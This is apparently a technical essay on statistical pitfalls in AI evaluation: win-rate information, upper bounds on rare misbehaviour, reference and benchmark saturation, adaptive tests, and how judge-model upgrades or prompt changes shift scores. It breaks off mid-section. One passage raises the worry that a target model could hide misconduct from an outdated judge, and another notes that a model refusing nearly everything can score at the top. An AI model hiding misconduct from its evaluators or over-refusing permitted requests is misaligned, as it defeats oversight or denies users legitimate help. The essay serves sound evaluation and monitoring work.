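In a Bradley-Terry model, the information each comparison gives about a model's strength is p(1 − p), where p is the model's win rate. This is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% but only 0.0196 at 98%, so estimating strength with the same precision takes about 13 times as many comparisons at 98%.

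| Win rate | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match 500 at 50% | Rise in win rate if log-odds grow by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 500 | 12.2 points |
| 80% | 0.160 | 781 | 6.8 points |
| 95% | 0.048 | 2,632 | 1.9 points |
| 98% | 0.020 | 6,378 | 0.8 points |

Models are harder to tell apart near the top of the scale, even though error bars in percentage points are shorter there. With 500 comparisons, the standard error is 2.2 points at a 50% win rate and 0.6 points at 98%, but the differences between models shrink even more. If two models differ by 0.5 in log-odds, the gap between their win rates is about four times its standard error in the middle of the scale and about equal to it at the top. GPT-4's 805 comparisons on the first AlpacaEval gave as much information about its strength as 144 comparisons against an equal opponent.

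### Ratings and rare behaviour

Average ratings have a similar problem. On a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, an average of 1.4 could mean that 40% of transcripts got a 2 and the rest got a 1. It could also mean that about 4% got a 10 and the rest got a 1, which is far more worrying. When an average is near the end of the scale, evaluators should publish the whole distribution of ratings.

Rates of bad behaviour often reach zero, but zero cases in a test don't prove a true rate of zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

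$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million conversations. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without misbehavior.

The limit also holds only if the runs are independent. A thousand runs made up of 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios are weaker evidence, because attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If none of the 20 scenarios provokes the behaviour, up to 14% of all such scenarios still might. If the judge misses half of the real cases, the limit for 1,000 independent runs doubles to 0.6%.

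Comparing two models whose rates of bad transcripts are near zero is harder still. Suppose one model has no bad transcripts in 1,000 and another has three. If both had the same true rate, all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. Progress is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has halved, an evaluator needs about 200 runs per model if the rate falls from 20% to 10%, but about 23,500 if it falls from 0.2% to 0.1%.

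### Why the steps are unequal

A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes one failure in fifty. The log-odds scale partly reflects this difference. On it, the rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 60% is only 0.41.

But the log-odds scale is an assumption. Bradley–Terry and IRT models usually use the logistic curve, and a curve based on the normal distribution often fits the data about as well. On the normal scale, the same two steps are nearly equal (0.27 and 0.25). The two curves differ mostly at the extremes, where there is the least information to choose between them. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly argues that the intervals between capability scores depend on modelling assumptions. Near a ceiling, an evaluator can often tell that a model has improved, but not whether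 it improved by more than the previous model did.

### Why a middling reference model works best

A reference model that beats almost every other model is as unhelpful as one that loses to almost all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this effect in their all-pairs experiment with 22 models and five judges. The table shows how closely the ranking from a single reference matched the ranking from all pairs. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst reference under every judge.

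| Judge | Best reference | Kendall correlation | Correlation with o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.5 | 0.965 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3 8B | o1 and o3 Mini | 0.965 | 0.818 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Four models tied | 0.948 | 0.662 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-4.5 | 0.957 | 0.766 |

These figures come from the paper's lists of individual references. Its summary table gives slightly different ones, such as 0.983 and 0.844 for DeepSeek-V3.

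These correlations form an upside-down U when plotted against the strength of the reference, with the lowest values for the strongest and weakest references. The pattern is less consistent at the weak end. Using Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model, as the reference gave a correlation of only 0.827 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers found the same shape on AlpacaEval with 11 models. The rankings based on the two best references each differed from the all-pairs ranking on one pair out of 55, while the ranking based on the worst, Falcon 40B, differed on 11.

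The o3 model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts reveal little about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a prompt as informative about two models if the judge gives different verdicts when comparing each with the reference. Averaged over all pairs, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61.1% with o3 Mini, the highest share. Even with the best reference, then, almost 40% of the comparisons are uninformative. These shares count a slight win and a clear win as different verdicts. If the judge recorded only wins and losses and its preferences were transitive, the share couldn't go much above 50%, because a prompt would separate two models only if the reference's answer ranked between theirs.

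The smaller the share of informative prompts in a benchmark, the more prompts it needs to tell two models apart. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, a five-point edge. An 80% chance of detecting this edge with a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 617 informative prompts. Since only some prompts are informative, that means 1,012 prompts in total with the best reference model and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. A statistical test that also uses the strength of each preference would need about 930 prompts at average informativeness. A ten-point edge takes only 251 to 341 prompts to detect, so the benchmark can separate clearly different models but not close competitors.

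Adding more references helps less than avoiding a bad one. In a test with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, which added references one at a time in 40 random orders, a single random reference had an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking. Using all 22 references produces the all-pairs ranking itself, a correlation of exactly 1, so extra references can add at most 0.08. Replacing the strongest model as the reference with a random one adds 0.10. A small pilot can also identify good references, because informativeness measured with ten prompts and at least three models had a correlation of 0.86 or more with informativeness on the full test.

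Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the reference matters about as much as the judge. Going from the worst judge to the best raised the correlation with human rankings by 0.18, and going from the worst reference to the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31. But the best and worst of 22 references will differ more by chance than the best and worst of five judges, so this comparison probably overstates how much the reference matters.

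A reference model of middling strength becomes a weak one as the models under test improve, so the researchers advise switching to stronger references. Each new reference keeps the test informative but changes its scale, so evaluators also need to convert the old win rates, for example with the Bradley–Terry method.

### Which part of the test has reached its limit?

A high score alone doesn't show that a test has stopped working, and saturation doesn't always happen near the top of the scale, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If they are indistinguishable at a lower score, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and better models may separate again. Their index compares the gap between the first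 and fifth models with its standard error:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

Of 60 capability benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7 on a saturation index, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. That count depends on their unusual way of calculating the standard error, which treats a benchmark with *n* questions as if it had only √*n* to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top five models on a 1,000-question benchmark score between 94% and 96%, the index is 0.88, but with the real number of questions it would be 0.01. Using the real number for all 60 benchmarks has little effect on their ranking (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same saturation category. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private.

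Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if models have really mastered the task. So when every new model scores 98% on an honesty test, the evaluator has to find out why. The models may in fact be honest. Or the scenarios may be too easy, which in an alignment test usually means that the temptation to misbehave is too weak. The judge's scale may also have run out, for example if its top grade covers both fully candid answers and answers that merely avoid a lie. Two checks help to tell these cases apart:

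| Source of the ceiling | Scores on harder scenarios, same judge | People comparing top-rated answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' behaviour | Still near 98% | No consistent preference | Keep the test to catch relapses, and report an upper limit on failures |
| Item difficulty | Spread out | No consistent preference | Add harder scenarios |
| Judge's scale | May stay near 98% | Consistent preference | Use a finer rubric or compare answers in pairs |

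When nearly every model scores at the top, harder scenarios won't help much if the judge gives its top grade to anything short of an outright lie. Mistakes in the rubrics can also create a ceiling below 100%. If 3% of the rubrics mark good behaviour as a failure, a perfect model scores 97%, and any model that scores higher does so partly by satisfying faulty rubrics.

### Matching items to models

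Harder items help measure strong models but not weak ones, which fail them all. In the Rasch model, an item's information about a model is again *p*(1−*p*), so the most useful items are those that the model passes about half the time. In the two-parameter model, the information is $a_i^2\,p(1-p)$, so items with higher discrimination $a_i$ are also more useful. Adaptive tests use this information to choose each item based on the answers so far.

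*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called ATLAS. It starts with an item of average difficulty and estimates the model's ability after each answer. It picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left, and stops when the estimate is precise enough, which takes between 30 and 500 items. On HellaSwag, an average of 41 items gave ability estimates within 0.157 units of those from all 5,600 items, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items.

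Estimated ability can also separate models with equal scores. Two models each got 83.3% of WinoGrande right, but one did better on hard questions and had an estimated ability of 1.2, compared with 0.6 for the other.

An adaptive test still needs some items hard enough for the best models. It also needs good estimates of each item's difficulty. Li and colleagues had data from more than 3,000 models on questions with right answers. Even so, when they calibrated the ARC benchmark on older models and tested newer ones, the error at the strictest stopping rule rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Alignment evaluators have far fewer models to calibrate with.

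In an adaptive test, each model gets different items, so only the estimated levels are comparable, not the raw pass rates. Likewise, an auditor that searches for scenarios likely to provoke a rare behaviour will find more cases of it, but the rate it finds should not be reported as the rate in ordinary use.

### Replacing a saturated test

An evaluator can replace a saturated test and keep its scale by running several models on both the old and the new version, with the same judge. The shared models then work like the bridging models between two references. If all the items in a version are about equally hard, the drop in a shared model's log-odds from the old items to the new ones is an estimate of the gap in difficulty. Here are three models with 1,000 runs on each version:

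| Model | Old version | Harder version | Estimated gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years old | 75% | 30% | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| One year old | 90% | 55% | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| Newest | 99% | 93% | 2.01 | 0.34 |

Evaluators care most about the newest model, but it is the least useful for linking. Linking with that model alone would put the gap anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7, and matching the precision of the oldest model would take more than 11 times as many runs. Evaluators should therefore introduce harder items while current models still fail a fair share of the old ones, and run older models on the new items before developers retire those models. The shared models should also cover a range of levels, because the new version may separate models more sharply than the old one, and evaluators can't detect that with a single model.

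### A precedent from capability tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models connect their benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It applies the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of an item, so each model *m* has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (its discrimination). In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so going from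 20% to 80% takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

As in any IRT model, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them through a benchmark, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

$$\text{index}=130+20\cdot\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

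On the original scale, the first GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65, so GPT-4 converts to 125. In a later Epoch AI list, based on more data, it scores 126.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have fixed scores, so they have no margin of error by definition, and the uncertainty about them shows up in the other models' scores. LLaMA-7B, which is far below both, scores 96, with a 90% interval from 86 to 103.

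The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so every included model has some scores away from the uninformative ends of the scale. Benchmarks can have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because most models still score close to zero on those benchmarks.

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can move a model's score even if its own results haven't changed, according to its *FAQ*. Claude Fable 5 led Muse Spark by 6.4 points in an earlier Epoch AI list and by 9.9 in a later one. Part of the shift may come from a change in method, since the earlier list gave GPT-5 a margin of error. The 3.5-point difference equals about three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, so comparisons over time should take every score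 from the same fit. Holding the difficulty of old items constant, as in *Growing Pains*, would keep published scores from changing, but it would also preserve any errors in them.

### What an alignment index would lack

An alignment version would have much less data. Many organisations run the same capability benchmarks, most of which have right answers. An alignment index would have to treat each combination of scenarios, reference model and judge as a separate benchmark, and few models would have scores on several of them.

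A single number would also be harder to justify for alignment. Even for capabilities, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Some alignment traits, such as truthfulness and strictness about refusals, are almost unrelated, so an alignment index would probably need several scales.

For some traits, more isn't always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option is worth the most on average, but a reckless model will pick the $500 and an overly cautious one the $10. They therefore give each item a band of suitable levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and multiply two logistic curves, with $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$:

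$$P(\theta)=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

The constant *A* makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band. A model that succeeds half the time could be near either edge, so its score alone doesn't show whether it has too little of the trait or too much. Only items with different bands can distinguish these cases. A top score can be just as ambiguous, since a model that refuses every harmful request may have good judgment or may refuse nearly everything.

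Item banks for this approach are at an early stage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 items for 28 traits, on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-4o wrote each item for an intended range of levels, and GPT-5.1 then judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. An index built on such labels could shift when a new model replaces the one that assigned them. Every intended range extends to one end of the scale, so no item was written to test for a band in the middle.

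Finally, an alignment index would need an outside check. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, and found a close fit (R² = 0.85). The nearest equivalent for alignment might be the rate of harmful incidents in real use, but such incidents are rare, often go unnoticed, and depend on what users ask each model to do.

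## How much do scores change when only the judge is replaced?

Converting win rates and extending saturated tests both depended on a single judge scoring everything. Two judges can give very different scores to the same stored responses. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review 183 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The share of papers rated above the acceptance threshold was 62% with the older version and 10% with the newer one.

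### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge as a function that turns a response *x* into a score:

$$s_v(x)=h_v\big(\mathbf{w}_v\cdot \mathbf{z}(x)+b_v\big)$$

Here *v* is the judge's version, and $\mathbf{z}(x)$ lists assessments on separate criteria. The weights $\mathbf{w}_v$ determine how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ adds a constant, and the increasing function $h_v$ turns the total into a point on the rating scale. A new version can change the weights, the constant or the function.

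Suppose a judge rates misbehaviour in transcripts by combining scores for deception and harm, each from 0 to 10. The old judge weights deception at 0.7 and harm at 0.3. Each of the last three columns shows a possible replacement.

| Transcript | Deception | Harm | Old judge | One point added | Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | Flattened scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6 |
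| B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 6 |

The first replacement raises every score by one point, so subtracting a point restores the old scores. The second changes the order. A and C both scored 6.2 before but now differ by three points, so no conversion table can give the right new score for both. The third leaves the scale with too little resolution for conversion to be useful. A single function *g* from old scores to new ones, which the first section needed for comparing ranks, generally exists only if the weights keep their proportions.

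### Three upgrades tested on research proposals

Zhang and Yang compared an older and a newer version of three open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. They stored the exact weights, so no company could alter a judge during the experiment. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on machine learning papers, for which human reviewers had already rated the soundness and confirmed specific flaws. Of these, 48 served as anchor responses (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary), and the other 300 formed the pool. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the prompts and analysis for each stage before any judge began scoring in that stage.

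The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SDs) of the scores. The pool figures for Qwen and Gemma cover 220 of the 300 proposals.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift, pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors, in SDs | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
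| Kendall correlation of old and new scores | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs under the new judge | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Switching to the new version of Qwen mostly shifted scores by a constant. The new version was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and on the proposals that human reviewers had ranked in the weakest, middle and strongest thirds.

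Replacing a judge with a better one can make old and new scores less comparable. Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 SDs stricter on the weakest third of proposals, but 0.20 SDs more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. This looks like an improvement, because the new version separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old one, and its scores correlated at 0.59 with the human soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

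Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. With so many ties, the top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks them, so the 59% turnover is weak evidence of the judge's preferences. The model had evidently processed the proposals, though. It wrote a different justification for each one, so an evaluator who read a few would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model used its scale normally on 48 pieces of code.

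Some of the turnover is due to chance, because a judge can score the same proposal differently on different runs. Zhang and Yang had all six judges score the pool again. The new versions still disagreed with the old ones more than either version disagreed with itself. The excess was 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Total turnover was 34% to 52% in this follow-up, compared with 37% to 59% in the main results, so the size of the excess is less certain than its existence.

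Newer models might also score differently because they know more about a topic. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 SDs, which could be chance, and a list of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The lists of relevant facts deliberately left out almost all the flaws that reviewers had found, so expert notes might still bring two judges closer together.

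### Why a simple correction failed

If only the origin and the spacing of the scale had changed, a straight line would convert old scores to new ones. Zhang and Yang fitted

$$s_{\text{new}}\approx\gamma\,s_{\text{old}}+\delta$$

to 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. (They left out Mistral, whose new scores were nearly constant.) For Qwen, the line overshot and turned a gap of 0.18 SDs in one direction into one of 0.20 SDs in the other. For Gemma, it turned a gap of 0.06 SDs into one of 0.74.

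The Gemma failure came partly from the anchors. The old judge had scored all of them between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope. The fitted line had a slope of 2.5 and a constant of −11.67, so an old score of 7 became 5.8, and an old score of 4 would have become −1.7. A test with a wide mix of sound and flawed anchors can still have this problem if the old judge gave them similar scores.

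Fitting the line to more representative data helped for Qwen. When Zhang and Yang used 80 random proposals from the pool, the line typically removed 81% of the average gap. For Gemma, lines fitted the same way missed the two-thirds requirement in 77% of attempts, though that is a harsh requirement when the average gap is so close to zero.

Scores for individual proposals were harder to convert than averages. Even a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how much their scores changed. For Qwen, much of that variation was noise, since the changes measured on two runs had a correlation of only 0.25. For Gemma, the correlation was 0.81, so most of the variation was real, and a conversion based on the old score alone missed nearly all of it.

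### A compatibility test before switching

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on anchors before using it. The test asks three questions in order, each with its own action:

1. Has the scale lost its resolution? If more than half the scores fall on one value, or the new judge separates sound anchors from flawed ones by less than 0.30 SDs, withhold the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? If the two judges agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run, rescore the old responses with the new judge or keep the old judge.
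3. Has only the origin moved? If the judges disagree on which side of the acceptance line more than 10% of anchors fall, calibrate the old scores on the anchors.

The thresholds were chosen after some of the data from the three upgrades had been seen, then tested on two new pairs of judges. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SDs stricter than GPT-5.4, separated sound proposals from flawed ones about as well, and disagreed with it about acceptance in 12.5% of cases. The recommended action was to calibrate. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 SDs and the two judges disagreed about acceptance in 33% of cases. A conversion curve fitted to the anchors reduced that disagreement to 19%.

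In the other pair, the judge changed from a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to a stronger one, V4 Pro, rather than from an old version to a new one. V4 Pro was 0.42 SDs more lenient, and the advice was again to calibrate. Zhang and Yang didn't follow this up on the pool.

These trials used only the thresholds from the first and third questions. The second question should have led to rescoring for the GPT pair, because the two versions correlated at 0.85 on the anchors, while repeated runs of each version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Qwen fails the second question too. As written, the test would rarely lead to calibration, so an evaluator would need to decide how large a drop in agreement matters. Rescoring is the safer choice for decisions that depend on individual scores. Calibration may be enough for an average if the anchors resemble the material the judge will score.

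About 24 anchors were enough to identify a healthy judge, provided they included known good and bad examples. But the anchors gave poor estimates of the size of a shift, too high for Gemma and too low for GPT. When a result is close to a threshold, Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a larger sample.

### Are newer judges stricter?

Evaluators often assume that newer models are harsher judges. The last two rows of the table are from Guo, and the rest are from Zhang and Yang.

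| Old and new judge | Material | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 220 proposals | 0.33 SDs more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 220 proposals | No clear change on average |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 300 proposals | 0.45 SDs more lenient |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 48 pieces of code | 0.79 SDs more lenient |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 48 proposals | 0.42 SDs more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 220 proposals | 0.73 SDs stricter |
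| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 papers | Acceptances fell from 68% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 papers | Acceptances fell from 62% to 10% |

Newer judges are not generally stricter, though there is some evidence that recent models from the largest American developers are when they review research. In Guo's two comparisons, no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. The trend wasn't steady, however. On a smaller set of papers, successive Opus versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, while OpenAI's models accepted few papers in any generation. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that severity changed in all five version comparisons, and that the direction varied even within a model family.

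The old judge's errors may predict the direction of the score change better than the new judge's release date. Zhang and Yang note that the old Qwen had scored sound proposals too low and its successor was more lenient, while the old Gemma had scored flawed proposals too high and its successor was stricter on the anchors. Guo's results partly fit this pattern. Human reviewers gave about 24% of all ICLR submissions an accepting score. Opus 4.6 was far too generous by that standard, but Opus 5.5 gave accepting scores to a smaller share than the humans did. An evaluator needs human labels to make such a prediction.

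Guo also investigated which part of the reviewing had become stricter. He removed the scores from the reviews that both Opus versions had written of 79 papers, then had each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. The newer version's critiques lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, averaged over the two raters. But when rating the same critiques, the newer version's acceptance rate was 14 points higher than the older version's. Together, these effects account for 21 points of the 51-point drop. The other 30 points came from the newer version's own verdicts, which were harsher relative to its critiques than the older version's were.

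The newer judge listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older judge. A third model found support in the paper for 83% of the newer judge's points and 87% of the older judge's, so most of the extra criticisms were grounded in the text. The newer judge noticed more faults, and recalibrating its scores can't add the faults the older judge missed to the older reviews.

Relative judgments changed less than absolute ones. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. If each version accepts its own top 30%, they agree on about 83% of papers, up from 57% with the original ratings. But the rankings still differed more than they do between two runs of the same version, which had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94.

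### Are newer judges more accurate?

Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate. Yang and colleagues' July 2026 audit compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges of general answers and technical questions with human labels. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the four datasets. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on one of these, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. No step between MiniMax releases made a clear difference.

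Larger and newer judges had weaker biases. The smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers swapped places, while the MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%. Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. With the smallest Qwen3, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Two judges with similar accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each picks the right answer in 75% of comparisons, they can disagree on as many as half of them if they never err on the same comparison. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tests for differences in accuracy, so its MiniMax results don't show that scores from one release are comparable with scores from the next.

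Results are similar in search engine evaluation. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found no consistent evidence that newer models are better at judging whether a document answers a query. On one dataset, Gemini Flash matched human labels most often in version 3.6 and less often in 3.7 and 3.8. Llama models improved more steadily.

### Can evaluators just keep the old judge?

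Keeping the same judge avoids a change of scale, but the judge may become worse at its task as the models it scores improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using small models trained as judges. They divided the models that wrote the responses into a weaker group, which solved about 25% of a set of hard maths problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. Within each group, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones written by the same model. They then trained judges on one group's pairs and tested them on pairs from both groups.

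Every judge trained on the weaker models' solutions was less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. Even if the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, that can't fully explain the drop, because nearly all the judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were more accurate on those than on the weaker models' solutions. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little or no loss of accuracy on the weaker models' solutions. Training the existing judge further often worked about as well as starting again.

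All of this concerns specially trained judges grading maths, where a solution is right or wrong. General-purpose models used as judges without extra training may stay accurate for longer. In alignment evaluation, the worry is that a target model could hide misconduct in ways an old judge never learned to detect. The model's misbehaviour score would then fall, and a check on old anchor responses would not reveal the problem, because the judge would still give them the same scores. Evaluators who keep an old judge therefore also need people to label some responses from new models.

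### The same judge model with a different prompt or client

A judge's scores can also change when its model stays the same but its prompt changes. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* gives an extreme example, in which a judge gave the same eight stored outputs average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three versions of its prompt. Researchers sometimes change the prompt deliberately to create a realistic case of judge drift, as in *Who Drifted* (2026), where the same model scores responses again under a stricter prompt.

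The effect of a prompt can depend on the judge's version. Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and asked them to rate accordingly. The newer version's acceptance rate stayed at 12%, while the older version's rose from 82% to 92%, further from the target. The software used to run a judge can also affect its ratings. Guo used Anthropic's coding tool, which adds its own instructions before the user's. Replacing these with a single line cut the older version's acceptance rate to 57% but left every rating by the newer version unchanged.

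Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten judge models under different prompts and rating scales. In one task, each judge was given the right answers and decided whether 600 responses to difficult questions were correct. The study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly pass an answer. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors, so a fall of 28.9 points means about six fewer wrong passes and six more wrong failures. This lowers the overall pass rate by only about 2 points, and the largest difference between models changes it by about 4. Shifts of this size could still matter for an evaluation in which most models score above 95%.

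### Evidence from safety-related content

The experiments so far mostly involved research papers, code, maths and general answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's other task is closer to alignment, because the judges rated how toxic 521 sentences were. Most ratings were near the human average. On a seven-point scale, the typical judge was off by 0.16 points overall. When judges rated how positive or negative a sentence's tone was, the figure was 0.07, and the human raters also agreed more with each other. Toxicity ratings were also more sensitive to the setup. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12 points. With a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did, perhaps because zero on that scale suggests a neutral sentence rather than a moderately toxic one.

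*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), a live safety evaluation, tests whether compressed language models still push back against social stereotypes. Claude and Gemini judged whether each answer endorsed a stereotype. A day later, Ferrara had both judges rescore 150 answers, half of which had originally counted as endorsements. Gemini withdrew 24 of its 75 endorsement labels and added none, while Claude kept all of its endorsement labels and added seven.

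Ferrara hadn't changed anything. The likely cause was that the program connecting to Gemini had updated itself and now put about 520 extra tokens in front of each request. No one ran the old and new versions side by side, so this isn't certain. Rescoring other sets of answers moved Gemini's endorsement rate from 12.5% to 8.5% and from 19.7% to 16.1%, but from 18.9% up to 20.4%, so subtracting a constant would not have corrected the results.

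If Gemini had been the only judge, this drift could easily have led to the false finding that compression made a model less biased. Ferrara later generated new answers from one compressed model with the same settings. Gemini's scores showed it endorsing stereotypes 7.0 points less often than the uncompressed model, while the first set of answers had shown a difference of only 0.4 points. Claude's scores showed almost no difference either time. Gemini had scored the uncompressed model's answers before Ferrara locked the program's version, and the new answers afterward.

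The rubric also affected scores. Some heavily compressed models just repeated the stereotyped opening they had been asked to continue. Claude at first labelled 55 of one model's 800 answers as endorsements because of this repetition, until Ferrara added a rule that repetition doesn't count. Without the rule, that model's endorsement rate would have been about 7 percentage points higher.

None of these studies had successive versions of a judge score the same transcripts of deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown. They show that replacing the judge can shift scores a lot, but an alignment evaluator can't assume that a shift measured on research papers will have the same size or direction on such transcripts, since even Mistral's collapse on proposals didn't extend to code. The evaluator has to run the comparison on transcripts of the relevant behaviour.

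The compatibility test needs some adjustment for that purpose. Under its first question, a judge counts as broken if more than half its scores are identical, but in a safety audit of well-behaved models, a good judge should give most transcripts the lowest misbehaviour score. The anchors therefore need to include many transcripts that people have labelled as misbehaviour, from mild to severe. If such transcripts are rare, evaluators can take them from older models or from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

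## How can a change in the judge be told apart from a change in the model?

Ferrara found out that Gemini's labels had shifted only because both judges scored 150 stored answers a second time. The same check can show how much of a change in scores comes from the judge. Let $J_0$ and $J_1$ be the average scores that the old and new judges give to a set of responses. The change in the published score then has two parts:

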